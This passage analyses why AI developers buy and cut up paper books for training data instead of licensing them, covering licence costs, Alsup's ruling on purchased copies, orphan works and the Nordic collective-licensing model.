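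Carolan (2026), in *Why are AI firms bulk buying and pulping books?*, argues that firms do this because it is cheaper than paying writers. The HarperCollins fee was nearly 400 times DuPont's average price. An obscure manual would presumably cost far less to license than a book HarperCollins still sells. But even at $100 a title, two million licences would cost $200 million, not counting the work of finding the owners and checking old contracts. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that has bought the book does not need a licence.

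Licensing would save paper copies only where the publisher could supply a digital file. For a recent academic book, the publisher usually could, so the developer would have no reason to buy a paper copy and cut it up. For a book from the 1970s, the developer might pay for permission and still have to cut up a second-hand copy to get the text. If the publisher has closed and nobody can find the author, nobody can sell a licence. Some Nordic countries deal with this by letting one organisation license whole categories of books, including those by authors who never joined it. US law has no equivalent for books, so Congress would have to create one.
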